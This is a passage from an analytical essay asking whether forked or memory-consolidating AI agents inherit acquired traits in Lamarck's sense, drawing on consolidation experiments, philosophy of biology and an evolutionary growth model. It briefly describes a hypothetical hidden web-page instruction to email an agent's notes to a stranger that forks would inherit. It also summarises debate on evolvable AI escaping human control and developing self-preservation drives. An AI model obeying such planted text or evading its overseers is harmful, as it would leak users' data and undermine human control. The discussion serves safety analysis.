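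*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes an alternative by the computer scientist Richard Laing, in which the machine inspects itself instead of storing a description. It builds an analyser that moves over it and identifies each part and its position. The machine uses this information to make a temporary description, builds a duplicate from it and then destroys the description. If the parent had a bent arm, the description would include the bend and the offspring would have it too. Laing pointed out that the offspring would inherit any characteristics the parent had acquired.

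Forking an agent is close to Laing's method. Snapshot software copies the agent's files and working memory, whether the contents came from the developer or from the agent's own experience. The difficulties that Freitas and Merkle list for self-inspection are also much smaller for software. Complex machines are harder to inspect, but a computer can read every byte of a file without interpreting it. A machine that keeps changing during inspection is also a problem, but E2B pauses the agent during the capture. One sceptic they quote doubted that a machine built from molecules could inspect its own interior, but thought the method might be practical for machines that exist entirely as information.

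A fresh instance is more like the offspring of von Neumann's machine, because the operator starts it from the model and its original instructions. OurArk falls in between, since a descendant can receive its parent's skills but not its parent's memories.

### Consolidation into weights

Consolidation means training a model's weights on an agent's stored experience. The developer selects traces of that experience to train on, then puts the new weights into use. Training can turn a written lesson into changes in the model's parameters, so what an agent learns can become heritable, which Weismann said could not happen in animals.

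In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) propose doing this every night for a programming assistant. They leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of add-on weights called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter.

To select the traces, a language model reads the day's conversations three times and extracts short statements of fact. It then turns each fact into 20 brief conversations of the kind the user might have later, since models learn a fact better from many wordings than from one. Because the three readings overlap, each idea ends up in about 40 to 60 of these conversations. The system trains the adapter on all of them. The next morning, the assistant starts with an empty context but has the previous day's lessons in its weights.

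Dennis and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated software projects, asking 1,146 questions about what had come up at the start of each. They compared it with compaction, in which the assistant repeatedly summarises its conversation to make room for more. They ran three rounds of compaction, each cutting the text to about a sixth of its length before adding a long stretch of new work. The consolidated model had no text to consult.

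| Share of questions answered correctly | Lessons from mistakes | User preferences | Project facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training and no text | 9.1% | 31.8% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| After three rounds of compaction | 36.3% | 62.0% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| After consolidation | 74.6% | 94.3% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| With the full original conversation | 93.0% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Consolidation clearly beat repeated summarising, but the test didn't include a searchable store of notes like SimSkill's, so it doesn't show that weights are a better place for lessons than files. The questions also tested only recall, and a model that can state a lesson may still not apply it during a long job. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the simulated conversations, extracted the facts, produced the training data and marked the answers, which may have made the test easier than real use.

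Training on new material can damage what a model already knows. *EVAF* (2026) describes a system that trains its add-on weights only when a trigger fires, and then for just five steps. The quantity it minimises is, in slightly simplified notation,

L(w) = average prediction error on B and R + λ‖w − w₀‖²

Here w stands for the add-on weights, and w₀ for their values when the system first attached them. B holds up to four newly selected samples. R holds four drawn at random from everything else the system has seen, so the model trains on old material alongside the new. The last term grows as w moves away from w₀, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

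Other methods skip the training step or keep part of the memory as text. The system in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) computes an adapter directly from a compact record of the user's sessions. The adapter captures general patterns, such as what the user cares about, but can't hold every detail, so the system also keeps the text of past sessions and looks up exact dates, names and figures there. With this design, the database agent's habit of checking formats might be stored in the weights and the exact format in the text.

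Developers can also pass learning to new agents through weights. In *Learngene*, Feng, Wang and colleagues take fragments of the networks that choose agents' actions and give them to newborn agents, which can then adapt faster to new tasks. They call the fragments "genes", select them for knowledge that isn't tied to one task, and describe the process as Lamarckian.

Consolidation changes which agents receive a lesson. A note reaches only the agents that get a copy of the file, and an adapter reaches only those that load it. But if a developer trains the date lesson into the main weights and releases them as a new version of the model, the lesson reaches every agent started from that version, whether or not it descends from the agent that learned it. A fresh instance could then write the date correctly with an empty notes file. The answer to both questions is then yes. With an adapter, the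 answer to the first is less clear, because the original weights are unchanged but the agent no longer runs on them alone.

A lesson in the weights is also harder to inspect. One lesson that Dennis and colleagues' system extracted was that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new, so the programmer should use hmac.digest instead. In fact Python has both. A programmer reading a notes file might spot the mistake and delete the line. After consolidation there is no line to read, and the model may use hmac.digest whenever the task comes up. This error does little harm, because hmac.digest works, but a user would have no reason to suspect that the model had learned something false.

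Removing the lesson would be harder still. The training set contains about 18,000 short conversations for each project, and they all shape the same add-on weights, so unloading the adapter would remove the false lesson along with everything else the assistant had learned about the project. To remove only the false lesson, the developer could find the several dozen conversations that teach it and train a new adapter without them, if the training data still exists. If the lesson had gone into the main weights, the developer would have to return to an earlier version or train again, and agents already running on the new version would keep the lesson until someone replaced their model.

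Earlier safety checks may also no longer apply once the weights change. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* warns that continual learning would have serious implications for alignment research that assumes frozen weights. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) argues that an agent whose model, prompt or policy changes through consolidation is in practice a different agent. It proposes storing the consolidated knowledge in a separate object that the operator can update without changing the agent's identity certificate.

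## Whether the inheritance counts as Lamarckian

People also pass on what they learn, and scholars have argued for decades about whether this makes human culture Lamarckian. According to Buskes (2013) in *Darwinism Extended*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought it did, because education passes one generation's knowledge directly to the next. Others think the label is a mistake. Most of their arguments also apply to forked agents, but some lead to different conclusions because an operator can copy an agent's memory directly, which nobody can do with a person's.

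In *Is cultural evolution Lamarckian?* (2007), the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner separates three ideas often grouped under Lamarck's name: the inheritance of acquired characteristics; directed change, in which new traits tend to arise because they would help; and transformational change, in which a population changes because each of its members does, rather than because some members leave more offspring than others. She argues that a population can have both inherited learning and directed change and still evolve by selection.

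### Three aspects of Lamarckian evolution

Forks show the inheritance of acquired characteristics if the phrase means only that the offspring starts with something its parent gained during its life, such as the date note. Critics of the Lamarckian label define inheritance more strictly, and most of the problems discussed below come from that stricter definition.

In Lamarck's account of directed change, a new environment gives animals new needs, the needs lead to new habits, and the habits reshape the body to suit the environment. An animal didn't have to want a longer neck. The impression that it did comes partly from translators who turned the French *besoin* (need) into "want" or "desire" (Kronfeldner 2005, *Darwinism, Memes, and Creativity*). So it doesn't matter here whether a language model wants anything.

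What matters is whether useful changes are more likely to arise because they are useful. In symbols, change is directed if

P(change arises | it would help) > P(change arises | it would not help)

Kronfeldner uses "coupling" for a correlation between the factors that produce new traits and the factors that select among them. Genetic mutation lacks this coupling, but the date note has it, because the strict format that makes agents fail also prompted the note.

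Agents do not fully match Lamarck's theory, though, because it holds that the changes an environment brings about are always adaptive, and agents sometimes write notes that are wrong. Even a correct note may start with guesswork. The database agent tried three date formats without knowing which would work. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that anyone who goes beyond existing knowledge must proceed blindly in this sense. Kronfeldner replies that such guesses still draw on what the guesser knows, since a chemist working on a chemistry problem is unlikely to come up with an idea unrelated to chemistry. The agent likewise tried plausible formats rather than random strings. It recorded only the one that worked, so the fork received the result of the parent's trial and error.

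Forks differ most from Lamarck's theory on transformational change. He treated the members of a species as essentially alike and expected them all to respond to the same surroundings in the same way. His theory had no role for selection, because all the members changed together. In the Darwinian pattern, which Lewontin called variational, members differ, and the population changes because the proportions of the different kinds change.

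Suppose a company runs 100 agents on the database and 20 of them have the date note. During one week, another 20 get the error, work out the format and write the note themselves. An engineer then deletes the 50 agents with the most failed queries and forks each of the other 50 once. If all 40 agents with the note survive, 80 of the new 100 have it. The share rose from 20% to 40% because agents learned, and from 40% to 80% because the engineer deleted some agents and forked the rest. This population has inherited learning and directed change, but selection accounts for two-thirds of the rise.

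The numbers are invented, but one should expect this mixture wherever agents learn different things and leave different numbers of copies. The change would have been purely transformational only if all 80 agents without the note had learned the format in the same week, leaving the engineer nothing to select. An engineer could also transform the whole population at once by adding the note to every agent's file, but then no agent would have inherited anything from a parent.

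Buskes argues that a process is Darwinian if improvements build up because each round of selection starts from the results of the last, and that the variation needn't be random. Farmers choose which animals to breed, and genetic engineers even choose the mutations, yet improvements still accumulate. By this standard, selection by an engineer can count as Darwinian even when agents produced the variants on purpose.

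*Why we need a generalized Darwinism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) argues that Lamarckian inheritance would always need a Darwinian explanation to complete it. Stretching can lengthen a giraffe's neck only if giraffes already have bodies that respond to use by growing, and natural selection explains why animals have such bodies. The counterpart in an agent is its tendency to read an error message and try another format, which comes from the model's training and its developers' instructions. Agents therefore also need such a tendency before they can learn anything worth inheriting, but it doesn't have to come from natural selection.

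### The objection from contagion

The philosopher David Hull denied in 1982 that social learning is an instance of the inheritance of acquired characteristics. He thought it was more like an infection. Hodgson, in *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, explains the objection with the example of a dog that catches fleas and passes some to another dog. If a trait only has to be acquired and passed on to count, then the fleas are an acquired characteristic that the second dog has inherited. Colds and contagious laughter would count too. Biologists who reject Lamarck know that dogs give each other fleas, and they don't see this as evidence against their position.

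The missing ingredient, according to Hull and Hodgson, is the distinction between a replicator and an interactor. Hull defined a replicator as an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications. An interactor is an entity that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that leads some replicators to leave more copies than others. In animals, the genes are the replicators and the body is the interactor. Fleas go straight from one interactor to another. Lamarckian inheritance would have to take a longer route, which Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, set out in a diagram. In simplified form it is

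G₁ → P₁ → G₁′ → G₂ → P₂

G₁ is the parent's genotype, or more generally its replicator, and P₁ is the parent's developed body and behaviour. The arrow from P₁ to G₁′ is the Lamarckian step, in which an acquired trait rewrites the parent's replicator. Reproduction copies this rewritten replicator to the offspring as G₂, and the offspring develops the trait, as P₂. Hodgson and Knudsen add that the parent's replicator must already contain instructions for the trait, and that the acquired change strengthens those instructions. Hull also required that the change make the organism better adapted to whatever caused the change.

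They have a good reason to insist on this indirect route for animals. A giraffe calf that inherited its mother's neck directly would be born with one as long as hers and wouldn't fit in her womb. It would also have her rheumatism and failing eyesight. The calf would instead have to inherit a stronger tendency to grow a long neck. In Hodgson and Knudsen's thought experiment about an imaginary Planet Lamarck, biologists object that the next generation is not just a photocopy of the last. A fork, however, is nearly a photocopy. It doesn't have to grow up, so it can start with everything its parent had.

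Before applying the strict definition to a fork, one has to decide which of three candidate parts of the agent is the replicator.

### Weights, memory or saved state as the replicator

The obvious analogy treats the weights as the agent's genes, since they are there from the start and influence everything the agent does, and treats its memory as an acquired trait. Under this analogy, the inheritance fails the strict definition at the Lamarckian step, because the weights are frozen and G₁′ is therefore identical to G₁. The date note passes from one agent's memory to another's without changing the weights, just as the fleas pass from coat to coat. The one exception is consolidation, which does change the weights.

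But the weights are an odd choice of replicator for a population of forks. All 100 agents in the example above had the same weights, so selection among weights could not have changed anything. The note, unlike the weights, left more copies in some agents than in others.

The memory note also meets the three conditions for replication that Hodgson and Knudsen take from earlier writers. The original helps cause the copy, the copy resembles the original, and the information that makes them alike comes from the original.

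If memory is the replicator, Hull has a different objection. He held that ideas are analogous to genes, so a person who picks up an idea has acquired a replicator and not a characteristic. On this view, a fork that receives a copied memory has received something like a copied gene, which is ordinary inheritance. Hodgson and Knudsen say much the same about a firm that copies another firm's written procedures. The second firm gets the instructions but not whatever else the first firm's staff developed while carrying them out. Copying an agent's skill library looks very similar to copying those procedures.

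This objection doesn't account for how the note was made. The agent first got a query to work and then wrote down how. If getting the query right is the trait and the note is the replicator, then every arrow in the diagram has a counterpart. The agent's success changed its memory, the operator copied the memory, and the fork succeeded too.

Hodgson concedes that people do something similar when they practise a behaviour until it becomes a habit. He still considers the Lamarckian label "misleading rather than strictly wrong", because habits spread when people copy behaviour. Someone learning a language imitates what the teacher says aloud, and it makes no difference to the pupil whether the teacher says a phrase out of habit or for the first time. The Lamarckian step from behaviour to habit is therefore a "causal cul-de-sac" that contributes nothing to what the pupil learns.

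Writing down what the parent learned can be essential for forks. When a user clones a directory of notes, the new agent never sees its parent's queries, so if the parent had solved the date problem without recording the solution, the clone would have to solve it again. A fork that also receives the conversation could do without the note, but only because the conversation is another stored record that the software copies directly. Hodgson calls the Lamarckian label misleading because people can't copy habits directly, so his reason doesn't apply to forks.

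A note can therefore come close to meeting even the strict definition. The first date note still fails one part of it, because the agent's memory contained nothing about dates for the experience to strengthen. A revised skill comes closer, because the library already held instructions that experience could improve. One example is the skill on comparing controllers, which SimSkill amended after its critic flagged a problem.

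The Lamarckian label now applies to almost everything a fork inherits. Whatever an agent writes in its memory results from something it did or read, so nearly every note it passes on has passed from behaviour to replicator to offspring. Calling this Lamarckian adds very little to saying that agents write their own memories and forks get copies.

Counting an agent's whole saved state as the replicator removes the distinction between replicator and acquired trait that the definition relies on. The saved state can include notes, skills, conversation and unfinished work, and any lasting change in the agent is already a change in that state. No acquired trait therefore remains outside the replicator to be written back into it. Either no change counts as Lamarckian or every change does, whether it is a lesson the agent learned or a corrupted file. One could still separate the saved state from the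 agent's behaviour while it runs, but the argument about memory would then apply again, with more material in the file.

*Misunderstandings within Memetics* describes a toy company that likes a doll that has ended up with a blue hat, and changes its recipe so that later dolls have blue hats too. This looks like a clear case of an acquired characteristic becoming hereditary. A critic could reply that the genotype is whatever the copy comes from, so the doll itself was acting as a genotype and nothing Lamarckian happened. But by that rule no inheritance could ever be Lamarckian, so saying that forks aren't Lamarckian would tell us nothing specific about forks.

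### Does a fork's memory differ from fleas?

Hodgson and Knudsen challenge their opponents to define Lamarckism in a way that excludes contagion. For forks, a fairly good answer is that a fork receives its memory from one parent, through the copying that creates it, and that the parent's experience shaped that memory. This definition doesn't mention replicators.

Kronfeldner (2021), in *Digging the Channels of Inheritance*, defines inheritance as the production of similarities across generations of genealogically related organisms. She describes biological inheritance as based on processes that are part of reproduction. She also warns that direction alone can't distinguish biological from cultural inheritance, since both can run from parent to offspring and between unrelated individuals. An agent's memory is more like culture than like genes in that it can change while the weights stay the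 same. But a fork already has its notes when it starts, whereas a child picks up its culture after birth.

The definition excludes ordinary fleas, because the second dog already existed when it caught them and the first dog needn't be its parent. It also excludes some exchanges between a parent agent and its fork. If the parent later tells its fork in a message that the database lists amounts in thousands of dollars, the fork has caught the lesson rather than inherited it, because the fork already existed when the message arrived.

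Hodgson and Knudsen exclude contagious laughter for another reason. Following the anthropologist Dan Sperber, they point out that laughter sets off a capacity that everyone in the room already has. They contrast it with a fashion in clothes, which can change what people are disposed to wear. The date note is more like the fashion. Although the model could always write dates in year-month-day order, the note changes the fork's default format each time the fork reads it.

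A parasite that passes from mother to young before birth is a harder case. Roundworm larvae in a pregnant dog can cross the placenta and infect her puppies. The definition still excludes the worms, because they travel separately from the process that forms the puppy and because the mother's experience did not shape them.

With agents, it's less clear what belongs to the process of creation. An operator can start a fully working agent without any notes, whereas a puppy can't develop without its genes. Whether copying an agent includes its memory depends on the product. A Hermes Agent clone gets its parent's memory, but a descendant in OurArk doesn't.

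Agents can also have parasites. Suppose the database agent reads and saves a web page containing a hidden instruction to email the agent's notes to a stranger. A fork would receive the instruction from one parent, at its creation, in the same operation that copies the date note. Only the condition that experience shaped the content can exclude the instruction from counting as Lamarckian inheritance.

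So the reply answers the flea objection if someone is willing to judge the contents of memory item by item. Hodgson and Knudsen could still object that real inheritance has to pass from one genotype to another. But they insisted on this because they saw no other way to tell inheritance from contagion, and there is another way for forks.

### Inheritance or continuation

Perhaps a fork is the same agent continuing, and so inherits nothing. A woman who remembers attending a meeting yesterday hasn't inherited that memory from her earlier self. Letta encourages this view by describing its export file as a way to re-create the same agent.

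This seems right if the original stops and one copy carries on elsewhere. The operator has moved an agent from one machine to another, and there is no offspring to inherit anything. Calling that Lamarckian would repeat a mistake that Hodgson and Knudsen find in writing about business, where authors apply the word to a firm that adapts its own routines but passes nothing on to another firm.

The claim that the fork is the same agent as its parent is less convincing when both keep running. By the next day, the parent knows that the amounts are in thousands and the fork doesn't. They now differ, so they can't both be strictly identical to the agent that existed before. The engineer would probably say that the parent is the original and the fork is new. One could also say the original ended and left two successors, like a flatworm that splits in half. Either way, at least one new agent began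 with memories from another agent's work.

Someone who favours continuation could still treat the two as branches of a single agent, one of which has learned something the other hasn't. There is a similar choice in counting strawberry plants. They send out runners that take root, so a patch grown from one plant might count as one plant or as fifty.

Selection needs a population of individuals that differ and leave different numbers of offspring. Whether the company has such a population depends on whether its 100 agents count as branches of one agent or as separate agents. If they are branches, nothing reproduced when the engineer deleted 50 and copied 50. One agent lost some branches and grew others, and its notes are ordinary memories. If they are separate agents, the notes are inherited and selection can act on them. The fork gets the date right in both cases, so the choice doesn't change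 what the agents do.

A reasonable rule is to count agents separately if each can learn, fail and leave copies independently of the others. By this rule, the fork that works on the second region's accounts is a new agent. A temporary branch that does one job and returns the result to its parent's conversation is closer to the same agent doing two things at once.

### Which memories qualify

A tested skill is the clearest case of an acquired characteristic. The agent wrote the date-conversion script in response to an error, ran it and kept it because it worked. This skill resembles the meerkat's skill with scorpions.

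A random remark in a log does not count as Lamarckian inheritance when it is passed to a fork. If a user mentions that she is about to have lunch and the log keeps the sentence, the fork will receive it, but the agent did nothing with it. The remark is something that happened to the agent, like a shattered bone. If the agent later works out from several such remarks that the user is in another time zone, and starts adjusting the times in its reports, that lesson does count.

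An instruction that a user typed is harder to classify. Suppose the user had said at the beginning that the database requires year-month-day order, and the agent had saved the sentence word for word. The agent would then have passed on the user's lesson without contributing anything. Buskes contrasts this with "guided variation", a term from the mathematical models of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which an individual gets information from someone else, modifies it through its own learning and passes on the modified version. If the agent found that one table also needed the time of day and added this to the user's instruction, the new note would be an example of guided variation.

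An instruction saved to an agent's memory could be identical to a note that the agent worked out for itself. Both would help a fork equally, but only the note would be an acquired characteristic in Lamarck's sense. The label "Lamarckian" therefore describes a memory's history, and a developer who only wants to know how well the fork will perform can ignore it.

A false lesson can also count as Lamarckian inheritance if the agent reached it through its own work, since Lamarck's second law covers losses as well as gains. Hull's definition would exclude a false lesson, because the agent is no better adapted for having learned it.

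"Lamarckian" describes forks fairly if it means only that a copy starts with lessons its parent learned. It misleads if readers take it to mean that experience has changed the model or that selection no longer matters. "Guided variation" is a more exact term for lessons that agents take from others and improve, but far fewer readers will know it.

| Definition of Lamarckian | Do forks meet it? | Reason |
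|---|---|---|
| Offspring start with what a parent acquired | Yes, if the copy includes memory | The fork has the date note before its first query |
| Change is directed | Mostly | Agents write notes in response to problems, but some notes are wrong |
| The population changes only because its members change | No | Some agents leave more copies than others |
| An acquired trait rewrites the replicator, with weights as replicator | No | The weights are frozen, unless a developer consolidates memory into them |
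| The same, with memory as replicator | No for Hull; otherwise nearly always | Hull counts the note as a replicator, not a trait; if behaviour is the trait, almost any note qualifies |
| The same, with the whole saved state as replicator | Never or always | No lasting trait remains outside the replicator |
| One parent passes on memory in the act of copying, and its experience shaped the content | Yes for tested lessons; no for stray remarks and unaltered instructions | The route excludes fleas, and the condition on content excludes parasites in the notes |
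| Any of these, if the fork is the same agent continuing | Does not apply | Inheritance needs a second individual |

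## How much faster inherited learning can be than selection

Long before anyone could fork an agent, people expected Lamarckian inheritance to speed up the evolution of machines. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design artificial organisms that could reproduce and evolve. They argued these organisms would evolve extremely fast because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control, giving it "a Lamarckian component".

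Farmer and Belin used human culture as their evidence. They estimated that people, by passing on ideas they had acquired, reached the moon in perhaps 50,000 years. Biological evolution is much slower. They argued that culture is faster because parents can transmit acquired characteristics directly and because people design innovations instead of guessing at random. We can't separate these two effects in the history of culture, so we can't use it to estimate the speed of inheritance alone.

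The inheritance Farmer and Belin described also differs from forking because it requires foresight. In their example, a giraffe realises that its young would benefit from longer necks and edits their genes, rather than passing on a neck it has stretched. They expected people to do this for machines at first, much as car makers revise a blueprint, and the machines to do it for themselves once they were intelligent enough. A forked copy gets its parent's notes even if nobody considered whether it would need them.

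In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar prediction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming".

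Lamarckian inheritance is only one of the mechanisms that could speed up AI evolution. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* also mentions merging models and borrowing other people's code. A language model might identify what would help it spread and then find code for it online. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Code borrowed this way doesn't come from a parent, so even if AI evolves as fast as Müller and colleagues fear, inherited learning may account for only part of the speed.

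### Boudry's reply

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close AI is to dangerous evolution. Müller's group distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the tests and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that all current AI fits the breeder scenario. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. Boudry thinks AI development still counts as breeding even though many developers and users now do the choosing, because medieval crops were also bred by thousands of independent farmers.

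Müller and colleagues object that farmers select for traits like milk yield, which don't affect whether they can control the cow. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system escape their control. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that developers can test a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders also knew nothing about genes. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

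This barely affects the claim about speed. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. But such direction is one of Farmer and Belin's two reasons for expecting artificial organisms to evolve quickly. An engineer who forks the agent with the date note is a breeder in Boudry's sense, but that doesn't slow the note's spread. Human control would slow evolution mainly if each generation had to wait for someone's approval, as an inherited change does in OurArk.

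Boudry's argument weakens the step from speed to danger, because a fast-improving population may still be improving at what people want. But part of his reassurance depends on evolution being slow. He expects that, unless someone programs it, a drive for self-preservation or dominance would arise only after thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be a fair guess about blind selection, but we can't infer from it how many generations a population would need if each generation started from what the last had learned.

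### Two lineages and a changed environment

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT address the question of speed mathematically in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, every individual chooses one of two actions. In each generation, the environment rewards only one of them, the same one for everybody. Individuals that chose it have *m* offspring each, and the others have none.

Suppose the agents' database accepts only one of two date formats each morning, day-first or month-first, and nobody knows in advance which. In the evening, the company replaces every agent that used the right format with *m* copies and deletes the rest. The agents use day-first with a frequency *f* given in their notes, and the database accepts day-first with probability *p*.

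If all the agents in a lineage always used the likelier format, they would do well until the first morning when the database wanted the other one, and then the lineage would die out. It is safer for the lineage to divide its agents between the formats. It then multiplies by *mf* on a day-first morning and by *m*(1 − *f*) on a month-first morning, so its expected growth, measured in logarithms, is

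I_p(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. If the database accepts day-first 60% of the time, the lineage does best in the long run when 60% of its agents use day-first.

Lo and Zhao measure how badly a lineage is adapted by its growth regret, the expected growth it loses by having the wrong *f*:

R_p(f) = I_p(p) − I_p(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

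The expression on the right is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of each outcome's true probability divided by the probability assigned to it. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A gambler who bets according to the wrong odds loses growth in a closely related way. Near the best value of *f*, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between *f* and *p*, so halving the gap cuts regret to about a quarter.

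Now suppose *p* changes permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. One agent in 10,000 happens to have 0.60 in its notes already, and all the others have 0.40. Lo and Zhao call these the adapted and maladapted lineages. If *q* is the adapted lineage's share of the population, the population's average frequency is

f̄ = q × 0.60 + (1 − q) × f

where *f* now stands for the maladapted lineage's frequency. The population's regret depends only on this average. Selection can bring the average closer to 0.60 by increasing *q*, and inherited learning can do so by increasing *f*.

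### Why selection takes 145 generations and learning 22

Under selection alone, the maladapted lineage stays at 0.40. On a day-first morning, 60% of the adapted agents choose correctly, compared with 40% of the maladapted ones, so the ratio of adapted to maladapted agents rises by half. On a month-first morning, the percentages are swapped and the ratio falls by a third, which cancels one rise. Six mornings in ten are day-first, so over five generations the ratio rises three times and falls twice on average, for a net increase of half.

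For regret to fall to 1% of its initial value, the adapted lineage has to grow from 0.01% of the population to just over 90%. That takes 29 net steps, or 145 generations on average. Lo and Zhao found the same average in 200,000 simulated runs.

Their Lamarckian mechanism keeps selection and adds inherited learning. In each generation, the maladapted lineage closes a fixed fraction λ of the remaining gap:

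f_{t+1} = f_t + λ(0.60 − f_t)

The parameter λ combines how much an agent learns with how faithfully its copies inherit the lesson. If λ is 0.10, the frequency in the notes rises from 0.40 to 0.42 in the first generation and to 0.438 in the second. After 22 generations, only about a tenth of the original gap is left, and regret is down to about 1%. The adapted lineage is still so rare by then that selection has contributed almost nothing.

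Over a long enough period, regret falls exponentially under both mechanisms. The rate under selection alone is 2Δ, where Δ is R_{0.60}(0.40), the adapted lineage's advantage in expected growth, or about 0.081. The rate with inherited learning is −2 log(1 − λ). The 2 appears in both because regret depends on the square of the gap. Inherited learning has the higher rate if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

which here means a λ above 0.078. The table gives the long-run rate for several values of λ, along with the average number of generations until regret falls to 1%.

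| | Long-run rate | Generations to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.162 | 145 |
| With inherited learning, λ = 0.01 | 0.020 | 223 |
| With inherited learning, λ = 0.05 | 0.103 | about 45 |
| With inherited learning, λ = 0.10 | 0.211 | 22 |
| With inherited learning, λ = 0.90 | 4.605 | 2 |

At λ = 0.10 the long-run rate is only 30% higher than under selection alone, yet the population reaches the target in less than a sixth of the time. Most of that difference arises because the adapted lineage is rare at the start, which causes a delay that Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. If half the agents had been adapted at the start, selection alone would have cut regret to 1% of its initial value in about 40 generations, compared with about 20 with inherited learning. If only one agent in a million had been adapted, selection alone would have taken about 200 generations, and inherited learning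 about 22.

The long-run rates can matter little, as the case of λ = 0.05 shows. The condition fails, so selection alone has the higher rate. But inherited learning reaches the 1% target in about 45 generations, when under selection alone the adapted lineage would typically still be less than half a percent of the population. Extrapolating from the two rates suggests that selection alone would catch up after about 320 generations, when regret under both mechanisms is about a hundred-trillionth of its initial value, too small for the difference to matter in practice. Inherited learning reaches the 1% target first if λ exceeds about 0.016.

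Learning can also be too slow to help. At λ = 0.01 the population needs 223 generations, more than with no learning, even though selection is still operating. The maladapted lineage keeps improving, so the adapted lineage loses its advantage before it has spread very far. By a rough calculation, the adapted lineage levels off at around 0.6% of the population in a typical run. After that, the population adapts only as fast as the slow learners learn.

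### Identical weights give selection nothing to sort

Inherited learning has an even larger advantage over selection when the forks have identical weights, because selection has no differences in the weights to act on. One agent may still do better than another, because language models choose their words partly at random, but its copies won't inherit that luck. This corresponds to starting the model with no adapted lineage, in which case selection alone never reaches the target.

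Selection among forks therefore needs differences in what they have stored, which come mostly from learning. In the earlier example of 100 agents, the engineer could spread the date note only because some agents had already written it. To select on weights, a company would first have to train several versions of the model. The figure of 145 generations is more relevant to that case.

For a lesson like the date note, λ = 0.10 is probably too low. The agent solves the problem once and a fork receives the whole solution, so λ is close to 1 and the population needs only a generation or two. Lo and Zhao chose 0.10 for illustration and did not measure it in any agent. λ might well be lower for a habit that takes many attempts to refine, or for a lesson that the fork stores but often fails to retrieve.

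### Testing the assumptions

The fall to 22 generations depends on each generation starting where the last one stopped, and not on learning alone. Comparison with the selection-only case doesn't separate learning from inheritance, because the agents in that case never learn anything. To separate them, suppose each agent closes a tenth of the gap during its life, but its copies start again from the original notes. Every maladapted generation then gets only from 0.40 to 0.42, and regret stays at about 81% of its initial value until selection reduces it. Selection would need about 175 generations to reach the target instead of 145, because learning makes the maladapted agents slightly harder to outcompete.

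Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, which would help selection most when no agent starts out adapted. An accidental change in one agent's notes might eventually replace 0.40 with 0.60. But the new lineage would start with a single agent, so selection would need about 200 more generations in a population of a million. That agent might also choose the wrong format on its first morning and leave no copies. Mutation would therefore make adaptation by selection possible, but slow. A high mutation rate would further narrow the gap between selection and inherited learning, particularly if many partial improvements could spread at once.

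The assumption that learning always moves in the right direction is more generous. Nobody tells the agents that the best frequency is now 0.60, and the mornings they observe can be unrepresentative. In any five mornings, there is about a 32% chance that day-first comes up at most twice, which is no more than expected under the old odds. An agent that saw only those mornings would have no reason to update its notes, or would update them in the wrong direction.

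Suppose instead that each day the agents move their frequency a tenth of the way towards whatever worked that morning, towards 1 after day-first and towards 0 after month-first. This gives the same average movement as Lo and Zhao's rule with λ = 0.10. But the frequency never settles, because each morning pushes it up or down, and average regret levels off at about a third of its initial value. The agents could do better by keeping a count of every morning since the change, but even then they would need roughly 600 mornings to bring average regret down to 1%.

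With so little information per generation, selection would be faster, because in the model one lineage already has exactly the right answer. The figure of 22 generations is therefore realistic only if agents learn much more in each generation than which format worked once. Real agents often do, since they may send hundreds of queries in a day, and an error message may even name the correct format. The database agent in the original example needed only three queries, because the correct format stayed the same and each query gave clear feedback. In a noisier task, such as working out which sales emails customers prefer, an agent might need very many observations before its notes were worth passing on.

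Lo and Zhao also count generations rather than hours. If one generation of learning takes seven times as long as one generation of selection, selection alone reaches the 1% target first. This could easily happen if an agent needs a day's work to learn something, while the company can test fixed variants in minutes. But selection needs a large population. The company would have to run about 10,000 agents to have even one adapted agent at the start, and 145 generations of them would be about 1.45 million agent runs. Learning doesn't depend on finding a rare type, so a company could use far fewer agents with learning.

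Finally, the environment changes only once in the model. If it keeps changing, copies may inherit lessons that are already out of date.

### Agents that search for improvements

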